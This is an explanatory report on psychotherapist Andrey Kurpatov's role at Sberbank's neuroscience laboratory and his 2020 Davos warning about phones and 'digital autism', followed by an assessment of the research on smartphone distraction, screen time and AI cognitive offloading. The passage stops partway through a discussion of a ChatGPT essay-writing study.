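# Andrey Kurpatov's warnings at Sberbank events and Herman Gref's support for him

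## Who is Andrey Kurpatov, and what did Sberbank hire him to do?

Andrey Kurpatov is a Russian psychotherapist, television presenter and author of popular psychology books. Since February 2019 he has been scientific director of the Neuroscience and Human Behaviour Laboratory (the Laboratory) at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which is majority-owned by the state. Sberbank also sells technology, often under the shorter name Sber, and calls its linked banking, shopping, media and other digital services an "ecosystem". In his best-known talk to executives, at the bank's business breakfast in Davos during the World Economic Forum in January 2020, Kurpatov warned that phones and constant online content weaken people's thinking and their ties to one another. Herman Gref, the bank's chief executive, has supported him.

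Sberbank is an unlikely sponsor for such a warning, because it builds apps, personalised services and artificial intelligence. Kurpatov's career before 2019 and the job Sberbank gave him partly explain why the bank sponsored it.

### The television doctor

Kurpatov reached a mass audience in May 2005 with *There are No Problems With Doctor Kurpatov*, a daily programme on Domashny, a new channel that about half the Russian population could receive. *Putting Russia on the Couch*, in The Moscow Times, described how a member of the public, usually a woman, sat with him in a softly lit room and talked through a long-standing but not very serious problem, such as insomnia, fear of blood or low self-esteem. At the end of the 42-minute programme, the guest told viewers how he had helped. In May 2006 the national broadcaster Channel One relaunched it as *Doctor Kurpatov*, every weekday afternoon.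 He called the move "a chance to talk to every single person". By then he had written about 30 books, on subjects from depression to sleep, and bookshops prominently displayed them, with his face on the covers.

Kurpatov came from a family of army doctors and studied at the Academy of Postgraduate Medical Studies in St Petersburg, where his father headed the psychotherapy department. Like his father, he believed that behavioural psychotherapy should include medical treatment, at least in Russia, because people there needed help with their mental state as well as good advice. In 2006 he owned a private clinic in St Petersburg but was not practising himself, and doctors he had trained saw the patients.

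Fellow professionals doubted the programme, though the ones who went on record had seen little of it. Viktoria Potapova, president of the Moscow Society of Psychoanalysts, had watched snippets and called it a symptom of a consumer society that wants quick solutions. She recalled a guest who kept telling Kurpatov that he was not listening to her. Valery Krasnov, who headed a psychiatric research institute of the Russian Academy of Medical Sciences, had not watched it but had heard many critical comments from colleagues. Kurpatov replied that his critics did not understand what was important. His better answer was that the sessions "are not psychotherapy" and that his task was to show the public what psychotherapy is and why anyone might want it.

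He nevertheless called the televised sessions "highly effective", arguing that a person who decides to solve a problem in front of so many viewers must be strongly motivated to change. That is plausible, but he cited no results to support it. He did not consult with guests after the programme ended, so it is hard to see how he could have measured the effect.

A television doctor could gain this kind of standing partly because he had few rivals. Psychotherapy had barely existed in the Soviet Union. *TV Therapy Without Psychology*, a scholarly article on the genre rather than on Kurpatov, describes how Russian psychoanalysis began enthusiastically early in the twentieth century but never became a basis for the wider culture. When Soviet ideology and literature lost their authority, Russians had little language for describing private life. Popular psychology, much of it on television, helped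 fill that gap, competing with religion and folk healing. A few hours before *Doctor Kurpatov*, Channel One broadcast a programme by Gennady Malakhov, a folk-medicine enthusiast who had written a book on treating cancer by traditional methods. Kurpatov presented himself as an alternative to Malakhov, but The Moscow Times reported that he also praised Malakhov for at least explaining to people why they were ill, whereas an ordinary doctor gave them pills and sent them away. Kurpatov's own work also consisted of explaining things to lay people, and he later did the same for executives.

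### His scientific standing

When Sberbank appointed Kurpatov, it introduced him as the president of an organisation called the Higher School of Methodology, the creator of a system of behavioural psychotherapy, a "renowned scientist" and the "author of more than a hundred scientific papers". News outlets that repeated the figure took it from the bank's press office, so their reports don't independently confirm it.

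Public searches have not yet confirmed the figure. Neither PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, nor a general web search turned up a paper by him. This is not strong evidence against the claim, since PubMed covers only part of what Russian-language journals publish. Until someone checks the Russian index eLibrary and the international index Scopus, the figure remains the bank's own description. The translation may also be misleading. One English version of the announcement uses "papers" and another uses "studies", but the original Russian may well be the broader term "scientific works", which can include textbooks and conference abstracts.

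The record does establish that Kurpatov is a medically trained populariser with a very large audience. His new employer, Sberbank, openly valued his work as a populariser. Lev Khasis, then first deputy chairman of its executive board, praised him as a man of both business and science, and mentioned his experience of "managing complex media projects" before mentioning his research.

### Gref's plan for the bank

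Herman Gref worked in government before he moved into banking. He earned a law degree in Omsk in 1990, became a vice-governor of St Petersburg in 1997 and moved to the federal Ministry of State Property a year later, according to *Herman Gref*, the World Economic Forum's official biography. He was minister for economic development and trade under President Vladimir Putin from 2000 to 2007, and has run Sberbank since 2007. He has also sat on the Forum's board of trustees, so he was familiar with Davos.

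By the end of 2017, Gref was telling investors that he no longer wanted to run a conventional bank. "I don't believe in banks," he said in London that December, according to a Bloomberg report that The Moscow Times published as *This Russian Doomsayer Doesn’t Believe in Banks, But He Runs One* (2017). Some European central banks had pushed interest rates below zero, which reduced what lenders there could earn on loans, and Sberbank expected its own lending margin to shrink. It planned to become a financial technology company that relied more on fees. For 2020, it targeted a profit of $17 billion and a 50 percent rise in income from fees and commissions. It also expected financial technology firms to raise their share of banking services from 5 percent in 2017 to 13 percent in 2021, and wanted to be among the firms that benefited.

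Sberbank had already begun spending. That same week it signed a binding deal to put 30 billion roubles into an online-shopping business with Yandex, Russia's leading search engine, and hired a Citigroup veteran, David Rafalovsky, as chief technology officer. It was also investing in mobile and internet services and a property portal, and testing remote doctors' appointments on its own staff. Gref's earlier attempts to move beyond ordinary lending gave some reason for caution. The bank had spent $1 billion on the investment bank Troika Dialog, which Gref dismissed four years later as a "historical business", and its expansion into central and eastern Europe had been unsuccessful. But Sberbank held nearly half of all Russian retail deposits and was making record profits, so it could afford to try again.

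That 2017 account of the plan included little about artificial intelligence. AI was much more visible by 2019, when Sberbank already had laboratories for AI, robotics, and virtual and augmented reality. In April it backed a new laboratory at HSE University in Moscow to apply machine learning to financial services. The university's *HSE Opens Laboratory of Financial Data Analysis* lists language processing and the interpretation of complex neural networks among the laboratory's subjects. By August the bank was negotiating with city and national authorities over a special zone for AI experiments in Moscow. RUSSOFT's *Moscow city aims to launch experimental platform for AI technologies* (2019) reported that companies there would get lighter legal and tax rules and access to the city's data for uses ranging from medical diagnosis to face recognition.

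### What the Laboratory was for

Sberbank announced Kurpatov's Laboratory during this expansion, on or just before 12 February 2019, when Banks.am published *Sberbank to create an emotional bond with users of its ecosystem* (2019). The Laboratory would work in Moscow and St Petersburg, study neurophysiology, social psychology and cognitive science, and apply the results in the everyday work of the group's companies.

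Khasis wanted the ecosystem's products and communications to become completely relevant to people's needs, and he wanted the Laboratory's work to form an emotional connection with everyone who encountered those products. He said the bank regarded this connection as "the basis of our competitiveness". Khasis did not spell out the commercial reasoning, but it is easy to infer. People seldom move their savings, but they can quickly leave a shopping or music app, so a company that earns more of its money from such services needs another way to keep its customers.

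Kurpatov's own statement fitted this aim closely. "The human factor has never been as important as it is now," he said, because the economy was going digital, management was growing more complicated and people expected more personalised service. He concluded that big businesses needed the latest knowledge about human behaviour. He did not suggest that digital life might be harming people, though he made the statement less than a year before his Davos address.

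The fullest description of what followed is Sber's *Neuroscience and human behavior Lab*, the Laboratory's own web page as it stood in June 2026. Most of the work it lists serves the business directly:

- The "Emotional Glue" methodology improves customers' experience of the bank's services. Sber gives no account of its steps, though the name recalls the bond that Khasis had in mind.
- The "Digital Avatar Model" increases customers' interaction with the company and personalises communication with them. The term can mean a character on a screen, but the Laboratory also analyses large amounts of customer data to create personalised offers, so a data profile that stands in for the customer is the likelier meaning.
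- The SberQ platform assesses current and potential senior managers.
- A data centre combines big data with neuromarketing, the use of measurements of the brain and body to work out how people respond to products and advertising. It identifies customers' behavioural traits and passes them on to the bank's recommendation systems, which choose what a customer sees, and to its scoring systems, which in a bank usually means the models that rate borrowers.
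- A consulting centre advises on products, communications and internal processes across the ecosystem.

There is also a research centre. It uses electroencephalography (EEG) to record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, eye trackers to follow a person's gaze, and skin sensors to detect the slight sweating that goes with arousal. The centre also lists magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and a transcranial stimulator, a device that alters brain activity from outside the skull. Sber describes some of the centre's work as basic research. Business units order the rest and receive recommendations "according to three basic types of human behavior": centrist, constructor and reflector.

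The instruments are standard, but Sber names the three types without defining them or explaining how the Laboratory assigns a person to one. Web searches found no published study that tests the scheme, though one may exist. Such a study would have to show that the same person comes out as the same type on two occasions, and that people really fall into three groups, since most personality traits vary by degree, with most people somewhere in the middle. For a bank, the type would also need to predict what customers do better than their age, income and past purchases already do. Sber may have run such tests privately, but without public results, an outsider has no reason to treat the three types as an established finding, however good the equipment is. Sber reports more than 440 journal articles and more than 700 patents, but these totals aren't evidence for the typology because they cover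 all its laboratories, including those for quantum technology and cybersecurity.

One of the Laboratory's studies, an opinion survey on AI, has reached the public in some detail. It asked about a thousand people in each of 2019, 2022 and 2025 to rate AI on 14 pairs of opposites, such as "controlled" and "uncontrolled". Ratings on most of the positive qualities peaked in 2022, according to *Лаборатория нейронаук Сбера* (2026), a report by the Nizhny Novgorod news site В городе N. In 2025 respondents still thought AI useful and progressive, but less transparent and less controllable, and more than 80 percent wanted its development to continue. Acceptance depended heavily on the setting. In 2025, 63 percent did not mind AI in online shops, 38 percent accepted it in banks and 22 percent in insurance, and 10 percent approved of it in surgery. The share who would choose a human over a chatbot rose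 from 61 percent in 2019 to 69 percent in 2025.

All three rounds used the same method, so their results can be compared to identify trends. The sample included only Russian city dwellers aged 18 to 55 who actively used smartphones and the internet and did not work in information technology. It left out older people and rural residents, whose attitudes may well differ. Companies can use the results to decide where to put a chatbot and where to keep a person.

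Kurpatov still appears to hold his post. The Laboratory's page listed him as chief research officer in June 2026, and В городе N quoted him as its scientific director on 24 July 2026. No later report of a change has been found. Commenting on the survey, he called the cooler view of AI a sign of a more mature digital culture. He said the Laboratory's task was to make dealing with the technology simpler, so that people could use it confidently and without anxiety.

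## What did Kurpatov tell executives at Sberbank's events?

Kurpatov delivered his warning at Sberbank's business breakfast in Davos on 23 January 2020. People who share the recording often date the talk to about 2019, and a 2023 upload on the Russian video site Rutube has added to the confusion.

Tatarstan.ru, the official portal of the Russian region of Tatarstan, covered the breakfast because the region's president, Rustam Minnikhanov, attended. Its report gives the day but not the year. The report describes Kurpatov as scientific director of the Laboratory, a post he took up in February 2019, which rules out January 2019. *Sberbank CEO says will step down if bank’s strategy pivots*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, describes Gref speaking to journalists in Davos on Thursday 23 January. Between 2019 and 2024, that date fell on a Thursday only in 2020, which suggests the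 breakfast took place that year.

The theme of the breakfast was "Personal Transformation in Digital Age", and Gref moderated. Kurpatov shared the programme with five other speakers:

- Sadhguru, the Indian spiritual teacher who founded the Isha Foundation
- Ngaire Woods, dean of Oxford University's school of government
- Susan David, co-director of an institute for coaching at a hospital of Harvard Medical School
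- Jacob Frenkel, chairman of JP Morgan Chase International
- Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates

They discussed how technology was affecting careers, ways of life and people's well-being, and what business leaders and governments should do about it, so a warning about phones fit the topic. No reliable figure was found for the number of people in the room or for views of the recording.

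Sberbank had held such breakfasts in Davos for several years, and the human side of technology had come up before. At the 2017 event, on leadership in a technological revolution, participants asked how to "maintain empathy, humanity and employee engagement", according to Tatarstan.ru's *Tatarstan President Rustam Minnikhanov takes part in Sberbank business breakfast at Davos* (2017). A year later, Gref interviewed Sophia, a humanoid robot, about the advantages and disadvantages of robots. Its answers were mild compared with Kurpatov's much darker message in 2020. Sophia said that technology is an instrument that can serve any purpose and that people should learn to use it properly, according to Banks.am's *Gref and robot Sophia talk at breakfast in Davos* (2018), which took the answers from the newspaper Vedomosti.

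Searches have found only one talk by Kurpatov at a Sberbank event in 2019 or 2020, the Davos address. The bank also held a breakfast on economic reform at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum on 7 June 2019, four months after hiring him. Tatarstan.ru (2019) listed ministers, the head of the state audit body and the head of the main business lobby among the speakers, but not Kurpatov. He may well have spoken at internal events that nobody reported.

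### The argument of the Davos address

Nobody appears to have published a transcript of the address, so the outline below follows viewers' written summaries of the recording. The summaries agree on the main steps of Kurpatov's argument, but the outline does not give his exact words.

Kurpatov described three brain systems and said that constantly consuming content keeps one of them, the central executive network, active. Neuroscientists use that name for regions that work together during tasks demanding focused attention. Kurpatov said that while this network is busy, the regions that do the thinking receive no energy. As a result, he argued, someone who is always online slips into a kind of mental hibernation, in which their thinking becomes stereotyped and they stop developing.

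*Digital (Information) Autism and Its Consequences*, an undated leaflet for parents from School No. 21 in the Siberian city of Nizhnevartovsk, gives a fuller version of this reasoning. It quotes Kurpatov on another point but doesn't credit him with the account of the brain, though that account is very close to his. In the leaflet, a "central" network handles incoming information. A second network, which picks out what is significant, works when people search for something or find their way around. In the third state, a person seems to be thinking about nothing while the brain runs through different situations, and unexpected insights arrive. The description of this third state roughly fits the default mode network, a set of regions more active during rest, recollection and mind-wandering than during most outward tasks.

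According to the leaflet, the three systems never work at the same time, so a person who takes in information without a break stops thinking altogether. It gives the example of a student who crams all night, remembers nothing in the morning and makes sense of the material only after some rest.

This part of the argument holds only if the networks exclude one another and the thinking that matters happens mainly in the one that content shuts down. In that case, the quality of the content makes little difference. A good lecture would crowd out thought much as a cat video does, because both keep the person taking things in.

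Kurpatov also spoke about how long it takes to start thinking. Someone who needs a long time to start and keeps glancing at a phone may never begin. Similar ideas were already available to Russian readers. In *Мозг освобожденный*, published in Russian in 2015, the neuropsychiatrist Theo Compernolle also divided the brain into three systems: a slow, reflecting one, a fast, reflexive one, and one that sorts and stores information. He wrote that the reflecting and storing systems alternate, and that the reflecting one needs about 20 minutes to focus on a problem. This summary of Compernolle comes from V. V. Nechunaev's 2018 article *Преодоление клипового мышления у современных студентов*, which is about teaching students used to information in short fragments. Whether Kurpatov drew on Compernolle is unknown.

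Kurpatov then turned from the brain to relationships, saying that young people can no longer maintain close contact with one another for long. He said they take little interest in what goes on inside other people, so people seem interchangeable to them. Even on a date, he said, they prefer their phones to the person they are with. He called this condition "digital autism."

He then said that society was becoming "horizontal", meaning that people no longer recognised anyone as having authority over them. In such a society, he said, people lose some of their skills and their capacity to learn, and education suffers. The apparent reason, according to one viewer's summary, is that hierarchies helped the older generation pass on its knowledge and experience to the younger, which is harder without them.

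Finally, Kurpatov said that people were losing the ability to picture a distant future, and that those who cannot do so expect easy success and tolerate failure badly. He thought this would harm the economy and civilisation as a whole. This was probably the most pointed part of the talk for an audience of executives and investors, since a person who gives up at the first setback is unlikely to finish a long project.

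Even if scrolling does keep the brain from thinking, that alone would not make people reject authority or lose sight of the future. Either change could have causes unrelated to phones, such as political upheaval or an insecure job market. Kurpatov presented all of this as a single decline, but each claim needs its own evidence.

He cited several findings:

- About 40 percent of children under ten in the United States and Russia are online almost constantly.
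- A 2018 study linked time spent on the phone with depressive thoughts and suicidal tendencies.
- An Israeli study of people who had begun using smartphones reported more symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), along with more social wariness, aggression and inner tension.
- A 2017 study by Adrian Ward, Maarten Bos and colleagues examined whether the location of a person's phone affects working memory and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems.

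His most practical lesson came from the last of these: people think better the further away their phone is. He also advised the audience on how to make the three brain systems work better, but the summaries cover this advice in much less detail than his diagnosis. They don't mention any demand that companies change their apps, though a short summary could easily leave one out.

### What he meant by digital autism

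The Nizhnevartovsk leaflet quotes Kurpatov's definition of digital autism as "a state in which people cannot sustain prolonged psychological contact with each other" and take no interest in another person's inner world. The definition does not mention phones, so one could accept that young people have grown more distant from one another without accepting his explanation for it.

Kurpatov used "digital autism" to describe a habit of indifference that he thought people had acquired. It is not a medical diagnosis, and the comparison with autism is loose, because autism is a developmental condition that begins early in life and many autistic people care a great deal about others.

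His label is also easy to confuse with "virtual autism", a term from the psychologist Marius Zamfir. *Virtual Autism*, a leaflet from Kindergarten No. 44, also in Nizhnevartovsk, describes it as a modern illness of children who spend too much time in front of televisions, laptops and tablets. Zamfir said their symptoms were identical to those of classical autism and that it was practically impossible to tell the two apart. This is a far stronger medical claim than Kurpatov's, and it concerns children who seem autistic to a clinician, whereas Kurpatov was talking about young people who look at their phones on dates. Evidence for one idea would therefore do little to support the other.

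The School No. 21 leaflet used the phrase much more broadly than Kurpatov defined it, applying it to people who skim articles and then leave irrelevant comments, people who struggle to remember words, and people who drop a friend as casually as they unfollow an account. According to its subtitle, virtual life makes people "stupid and cruel". Some of these complaints may be fair, but a label this broad explains very little. The leaflet shows that the phrase travelled from Kurpatov to parents in western Siberia, though one leaflet isn't enough to establish how widely people used it.

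### Where "digital dementia" comes from

Kurpatov did not invent the phrase "digital dementia", which is older than "digital autism". Manfred Spitzer, a German psychiatrist born in 1958, did the most to popularise it with his book *Digitale Demenz*. According to the author's biography in the Romanian edition, *Demența digitală*, Spitzer has run the university psychiatric clinic in Ulm since 1997 and a centre for neuroscience and learning there since 2004. He also presented a weekly television programme about the brain, so his career was similar to Kurpatov's, although Spitzer held a university chair.

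Nechunaev, citing the 2014 Russian edition of the book, reports that Spitzer credited the phrase to doctors in South Korea. In the 2000s they noticed more and more young adults with poor memory, weak concentration and dulled emotions, and regarded this as a new disease. It has not become a recognised diagnosis, and it differs from ordinary dementia, which usually involves progressive damage to the brain.

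Spitzer argued that the brain, like a muscle, weakens without use. The hippocampus, which helps form memories, produces new nerve cells, but he said they survive only if learning uses them. A driver who always follows satellite navigation never learns to find the way unaided, and a person who stores everything online has no reason to remember it. He also thought computers were unsuitable for learning because they do mental work that pupils should do themselves. He thought social media would probably do little harm to people who had already learned to deal with others face to face, but that children who did most of their socialising online might not develop properly.

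Kurpatov reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Spitzer worried mainly that devices take work away from the brain, while Kurpatov complained in Davos that they keep it so busy with content that it has no time to think. So if Spitzer is right, people should do more for themselves, such as reading a map or memorising a poem, whereas on Kurpatov's account they would benefit from doing nothing for a while.

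The phrase "digital dementia" does not appear in the summaries of the Davos address, and searches have found no dated source in which Kurpatov uses it, though he has written too many books to rule it out. In 2018, before Kurpatov joined Sberbank, Nechunaev named him as someone who was developing the idea of "information pseudo-debility", a term Nechunaev attributed to a professor, A. N. Alekhin. "Debility" is an old clinical word for mild intellectual disability, and "pseudo" means that nothing is wrong with the brain. In this condition, a person dependent on a stream of information stops wanting to think hard and forms an inflated opinion of his own intelligence. Nechunaev thought that the condition was curable, and that teachers as well as psychotherapists should treat it.

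He also acknowledged in writing that the definition was so blurred that one could find the condition to some degree in anyone. A condition that everybody has is of little use as a diagnosis. He used himself as an example, saying he had started listening to lectures on YouTube to broaden his knowledge and ended up playing them while he cooked and fell asleep.

Russian specialists also discuss the subject more cautiously. In *The problem of digital overload*, published in a Russian journal of neurology and psychiatry, Shavlovskaya (2025) wrote about "cognitive impairments in young people", a term that does not imply dementia.

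### Phones, content and AI

By 2026 Russian journalists were applying the term "digital dementia" to artificial intelligence. In July, Yulia Borta (2026) wrote in *Бот вместо мозга* ("A Bot Instead of a Brain"), published in the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, that search engines had spared people from having to remember, navigation apps from studying maps, and AI sometimes from thinking. She called digital dementia the diagnosis for people who depend on such help. Her examples extend Spitzer's argument about disuse almost unchanged.

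Kurpatov's Davos address was about phones and content, and he gave it almost three years before ChatGPT came out, so it was not an early warning of the same kind. AI already helped choose what people saw in their social media feeds, but according to the surviving accounts of the talk, he objected to the constant consumption, regardless of who or what selected the material.

Kurpatov may have warned somewhere that AI weakens thinking, but no dated talk, book or interview containing such a warning has been found. His only dated comment on AI found so far is a reassuring response to the Laboratory's opinion survey, which appeared a week after Borta's article.

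Kurpatov's Davos argument covers only part of what people do with AI. It would apply to someone who spends the evening reading a chatbot's answers, because that person is still consuming content. Someone who asks the chatbot to draft a letter and then goes for a walk has consumed very little and may even have gained time to think. The risk in that case is the one Spitzer described, that people lose skills they hand over to a machine, which psychologists call "cognitive offloading". Evidence about scrolling can't show whether such offloading does lasting harm.

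## Does the research support his warning?

Research supports the claim that using a phone, and possibly just having one within reach, can make it a little harder to concentrate for a while. Kurpatov went further in Davos, claiming that constant content stops people thinking, but the studies he appears to have cited do not show this. The Israeli study among them found less than viewers' summaries of his talk suggest.

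Without a transcript, matching his examples to published papers takes some inference. The phone-location study is the safest match. A student, Полякова, recorded the names as "Word and BASA" and the year as 2017, which almost certainly means Adrian Ward and Maarten Bos. An Israeli paper from the same year closely fits another of his examples, and the 2018 study he cited was probably an American one based on large surveys of teenagers. The summaries give no source for the claim that 40 percent of children under ten are online almost constantly. The Pew Research Center reported in 2018 that 45 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they were online almost constantly, so he may have had a figure for teenagers in mind, but that is a guess.

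### A phone on the desk

Ward, Duke and colleagues (2017) reported two experiments with undergraduates in *Brain Drain*. In the first, they randomly assigned 520 students to leave their silenced phones in another room, keep them in a pocket or bag, or lay them face down on the desk. The students then solved sums while memorising letters, which tests working memory, and picked the missing pieces of patterns, which tests fluid intelligence. Those whose phones were in another room did better overall than those with a phone on the desk. Students with a phone in a pocket or bag scored in between and did not differ significantly from either group.

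The second experiment, with 275 students, repeated the memory test, but some students switched their phones off completely. That made no difference, so the students were probably not just waiting for messages. Ward and colleagues proposed that ignoring a phone takes some attention, even when people don't notice they are doing it. In line with this idea, students who depended little on their phones showed no effect, and about three-quarters of the students in the first experiment believed that the phone's location had not affected them at all.

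In the second experiment, students whose phones were on the desk scored an average of 4.67 points lower on the memory test than those whose phones were in another room. The published statistics imply a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary, of about 12 points. With that spread, losing 4.67 points would move a student from the middle of the other-room group to about its 35th percentile. If one student were picked at random from each group, the one whose phone was in the other room would score higher about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if the phone's location made no difference. A drop like that could matter in an exam. But the estimate is imprecise, because the same statistics are compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about 1 to 8 points.

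The effect may also be zero. Ruiz Pardo and Minda (2022) repeated the tasks and conditions of the second experiment and found no difference between the phone locations. FORRT's *Brain Drain*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts, but both have the same authors and almost the same title, so they are probably two versions of one study.

Other researchers have found an effect. Skowronek, Seifert and Lindberg (2023), in *The mere presence of a smartphone reduces basal attentional performance*, found that people aged 20 to 34 did worse on a concentration test when a phone was present. Böttger, Poschik and Zierer (2023), in *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist?*, pooled 43 results from 22 studies and found a negative effect overall, though the results varied a good deal. But their average combines studies in which people used a phone with studies in which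 it was merely nearby. Using a phone during a task is an obvious distraction, so the average is weak evidence about a phone that nobody touches. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam*, a later paper, describes the research on mere presence as mixed, with one study finding a benefit in some settings.

Kurpatov's practical lesson is that people think better the further away their phone is. This effect is probably small and may not exist, but leaving a phone in another room has almost no downside, so the advice is still reasonable.

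These experiments offer less support for his theory of the brain. The students' phones were silent and unused, so they were not consuming content. The abilities that suffered, holding information in mind and reasoning through new problems, also depend on focused attention. In Davos, Kurpatov blamed the network that supports focused attention for crowding out thought, whereas Ward and colleagues treated attention as necessary for thought. They also did not test whether the students' abilities were still lower the next day.

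### The Israeli experiment

In 2013 and 2014, some young adults had still never owned a smartphone. *Answering the missed call* (Hadar, Hadas and colleagues, 2017) compared 35 of them with 16 very heavy users selected from 2,711 people through questionnaires about phone dependence. The researchers then gave smartphones to 12 of the non-users, chosen at random, and left 16 others with their old phones. Three months later they tested both groups again.

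Impulsive people may be drawn to phones, so the comparison with heavy users cannot show whether phone use makes people impulsive. The three-month trial can test for a causal effect because participants were randomly chosen to receive a phone.

| Measure | Heavy users compared with non-users | Effect of three months with a first smartphone |
|---|---|---|
| ADHD symptoms | Higher | No significant effect |
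| Worry about other people's approval | Higher, though only just short of significance | Increased |
| Accuracy in fast mental arithmetic | Lower | Fell |
| Preference for money now over more money later | Stronger | No significant effect |
| Short-term memory for patterns | No significant difference | No significant effect |
| Depression | No significant difference | No significant effect |
| Response of the right prefrontal cortex to a magnetic pulse | Weaker | No significant effect |

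If this was Kurpatov's source for saying that new smartphone users showed more ADHD symptoms and aggression, he or the people who summarised him confused the two parts of the study. The heavy users had more ADHD symptoms, but the trial did not show that a phone caused them. Hadar and colleagues did not measure aggression. They cited earlier work linking worry about approval to hostility, which is much weaker evidence for the claim.

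The new smartphone users became more worried about approval, which gives Kurpatov some support, since he also mentioned social wariness. But the result fits poorly with the indifference to other people that he called digital autism. It doesn't refute him, because someone can crave approval and still be incurious about others.

The money test comes closest to his claim that people are losing sight of the distant future. Heavy users were more willing to take a smaller sum now over a larger one later. Three months with a phone did not produce that impatience, so it may have preceded the heavy use. The memory result does not support the idea of "digital dementia" either.

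Even the trial's positive findings need caution, because it measured about ten outcomes in 28 people. The usual threshold allows a 5 percent risk of a false alarm on each test, so ten independent tests would produce at least one false alarm about 40 percent of the time. A strict correction would lower the threshold to 0.5 percent, and neither the approval result (1.8 percent) nor the arithmetic result (3 percent) would meet it. Hadar and colleagues called the report preliminary and asked for larger samples, which would be hard to get now that so few young adults have never used a smartphone.

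### Screen time, depression and suicide

Kurpatov's 2018 example was probably a paper by Jean Twenge and colleagues on American adolescents. They used two national surveys with about half a million respondents, along with official suicide figures. Teenagers who spent more time on phones and social media were more likely to report depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and these problems became more common after 2010.

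The surveys asked each teenager only once, so they cannot establish whether phone use or depression came first. A depressed teenager may spend more time on a phone, or something else, such as loneliness or poor sleep, may lead to both. Hadar and colleagues made the same criticism of earlier work, including a survey of 5,051 adolescents in which heavy phone users were more likely to have attempted suicide. The timing of the national rise is suggestive, but many other things also changed in those years.

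Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski returned to the question in 2019 with data on 355,358 adolescents, including the two American surveys that Twenge had used. Researchers can analyse such surveys in thousands of defensible ways, depending on which questions they combine and which background factors they allow for. Orben and Przybylski ran the alternative analyses instead of choosing one. They found that more use of digital technology was associated with lower well-being, but explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in teenagers' well-being.

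That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. A teenager who used screens more than about 84 percent of their peers did would, on average, be at about the 47th or 48th percentile of well-being instead of the 50th. Nobody would notice such a difference in one child. This makes it difficult to use the survey correlations as evidence of a general decline. But the reanalysis doesn't show that phones are safe for everyone, because a small average effect could hide serious harm to a minority, and general well-being is different from suicide risk.

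### Does content put thinking to sleep?

Kurpatov's account of the brain has some truth to it. Activity in the default mode network often rises as activity in networks for outward attention falls. But imaging research contradicts his assumption that the networks exclude one another.

Kalina Christoff and colleagues (2009) scanned people's brains during a dull task and interrupted them to ask whether their minds had wandered. During mind-wandering, regions of the default mode network and the central executive network were active together. Roger Beaty and colleagues (2018) scanned people while they thought of unusual uses for everyday objects. People with more original ideas had stronger connections between these two networks and a third, which picks out what is important. Useful thought seems to involve the networks working together, whereas Kurpatov presented them as taking turns.

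Consuming content does not reliably shut down the default mode network either. Erez Simony and colleagues (2016) played people a spoken story and found that the network's regions responded in a coordinated way that was similar across listeners. The pattern weakened when they scrambled the story. Following a narrative means relating each new event to what came before, which probably requires thinking.

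The idea that the thinking regions receive no energy is also wrong if he meant it literally. The neurologist Marcus Raichle, whose group named the default mode network, has estimated that a demanding task usually changes the brain's energy use by less than 5 percent. The brain uses a lot of energy even at rest, and every healthy region continues to receive energy while a person watches videos.

*Acute smartphone use impairs vigilance and inhibition capacities* tested the effect of content more directly by comparing 45 minutes of phone use with watching a documentary. Both activities left people similarly tired and drowsy, but only the phone users then did worse on tests of staying alert and holding back a response. If taking in content were itself the problem, the documentary should have had a similar effect. Constantly switching between items on a phone may matter more, but the experiment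 did not isolate that, and it tested alertness, which is only a small part of thinking.

Part of his argument does not depend on which brain networks are active. A person who fills every spare minute with a phone has less time to reflect.

Whether heavy use changes the brain permanently is a separate question. Hoehe and Thibaut (2020), in *Going digital*, introduced ten articles on the subject and concluded that digital technology may have both good and bad effects on the brain and behaviour. Some of that work found differences in brain structure between heavy and light users among children and adolescents, but those differences may have existed beforehand. In *Мозг на аутсорсинге*, a 2026 interview in Kommersant, the sociologist Alexander Maksimenko of HSE University said the real question is whether a person who gave up the smartphone tomorrow would regain their original abilities. To find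 out, researchers would have to measure people before they began using smartphones heavily, while they were doing so and after they stopped. Hadar and colleagues came closest to this, but their participants kept their phones.

### A Russian psychiatric review

Some Russian psychiatrists share much of Kurpatov's alarm but concede that little has been proved. Nikolay Neznanov and Aleksandr Kotsyubinsky, of the Bekhterev psychiatric research centre in St Petersburg, and Daniil Kotsyubinsky, of the city's European University, published *Информационная психиатрия* (2025) in the debate section of the centre's journal. They describe the internet as a source of chaos that makes society more anxious, and quote an earlier description of it as a "tsunami" of rubbish, some of it toxic.

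Yet they also list what remains unsettled. Nobody has proved that excessive use of digital technology and social media causes mental illness in children and adolescents. It is unclear whether anxious and depressed teenagers use social media more than others do. Research questionnaires on smartphone use do not accurately measure what people do with their phones, which undermines many findings about psychological harm. The two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, contain no diagnosis for problematic use of the internet or social media. Only gaming disorder has diagnostic criteria, and critics have objected that these could stigmatise professional players.

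Because of this lack of agreement, Neznanov and the Kotsyubinskys propose a broader theory that a surplus of contradictory information keeps eroding shared norms. They call the result "anomie," a term from the sociologist Émile Durkheim. The theory resembles Kurpatov's complaint about a "horizontal" society and has the same weakness. Both describe the internet too generally to separate its influence from that of other social changes. The list of open questions is much better supported than the theory.

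### Does the worry fare better for AI?

Studies of people using AI have found some stronger evidence of lost learning. The studies below all appeared after the Davos address and test a different idea, cognitive offloading, so they cannot confirm what Kurpatov said there about phones and content.

The best-known study is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere used EEG to record the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used no tool. Coordination between brain regions was weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups.

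Weaker coordination during a task may only mean that ChatGPT was doing part of the work. Lasting harm would still appear when people wrote without it. Kosmyna and colleagues tested for this in a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without help and again showed weaker coordination than practised unaided writers. But only 18 people returned for that session, and nine of them had switched from ChatGPT to writing alone. In a published comment, Milan Stankovic and colleagues also criticised the sample size, the EEG analysis and inconsistent reporting of the results.

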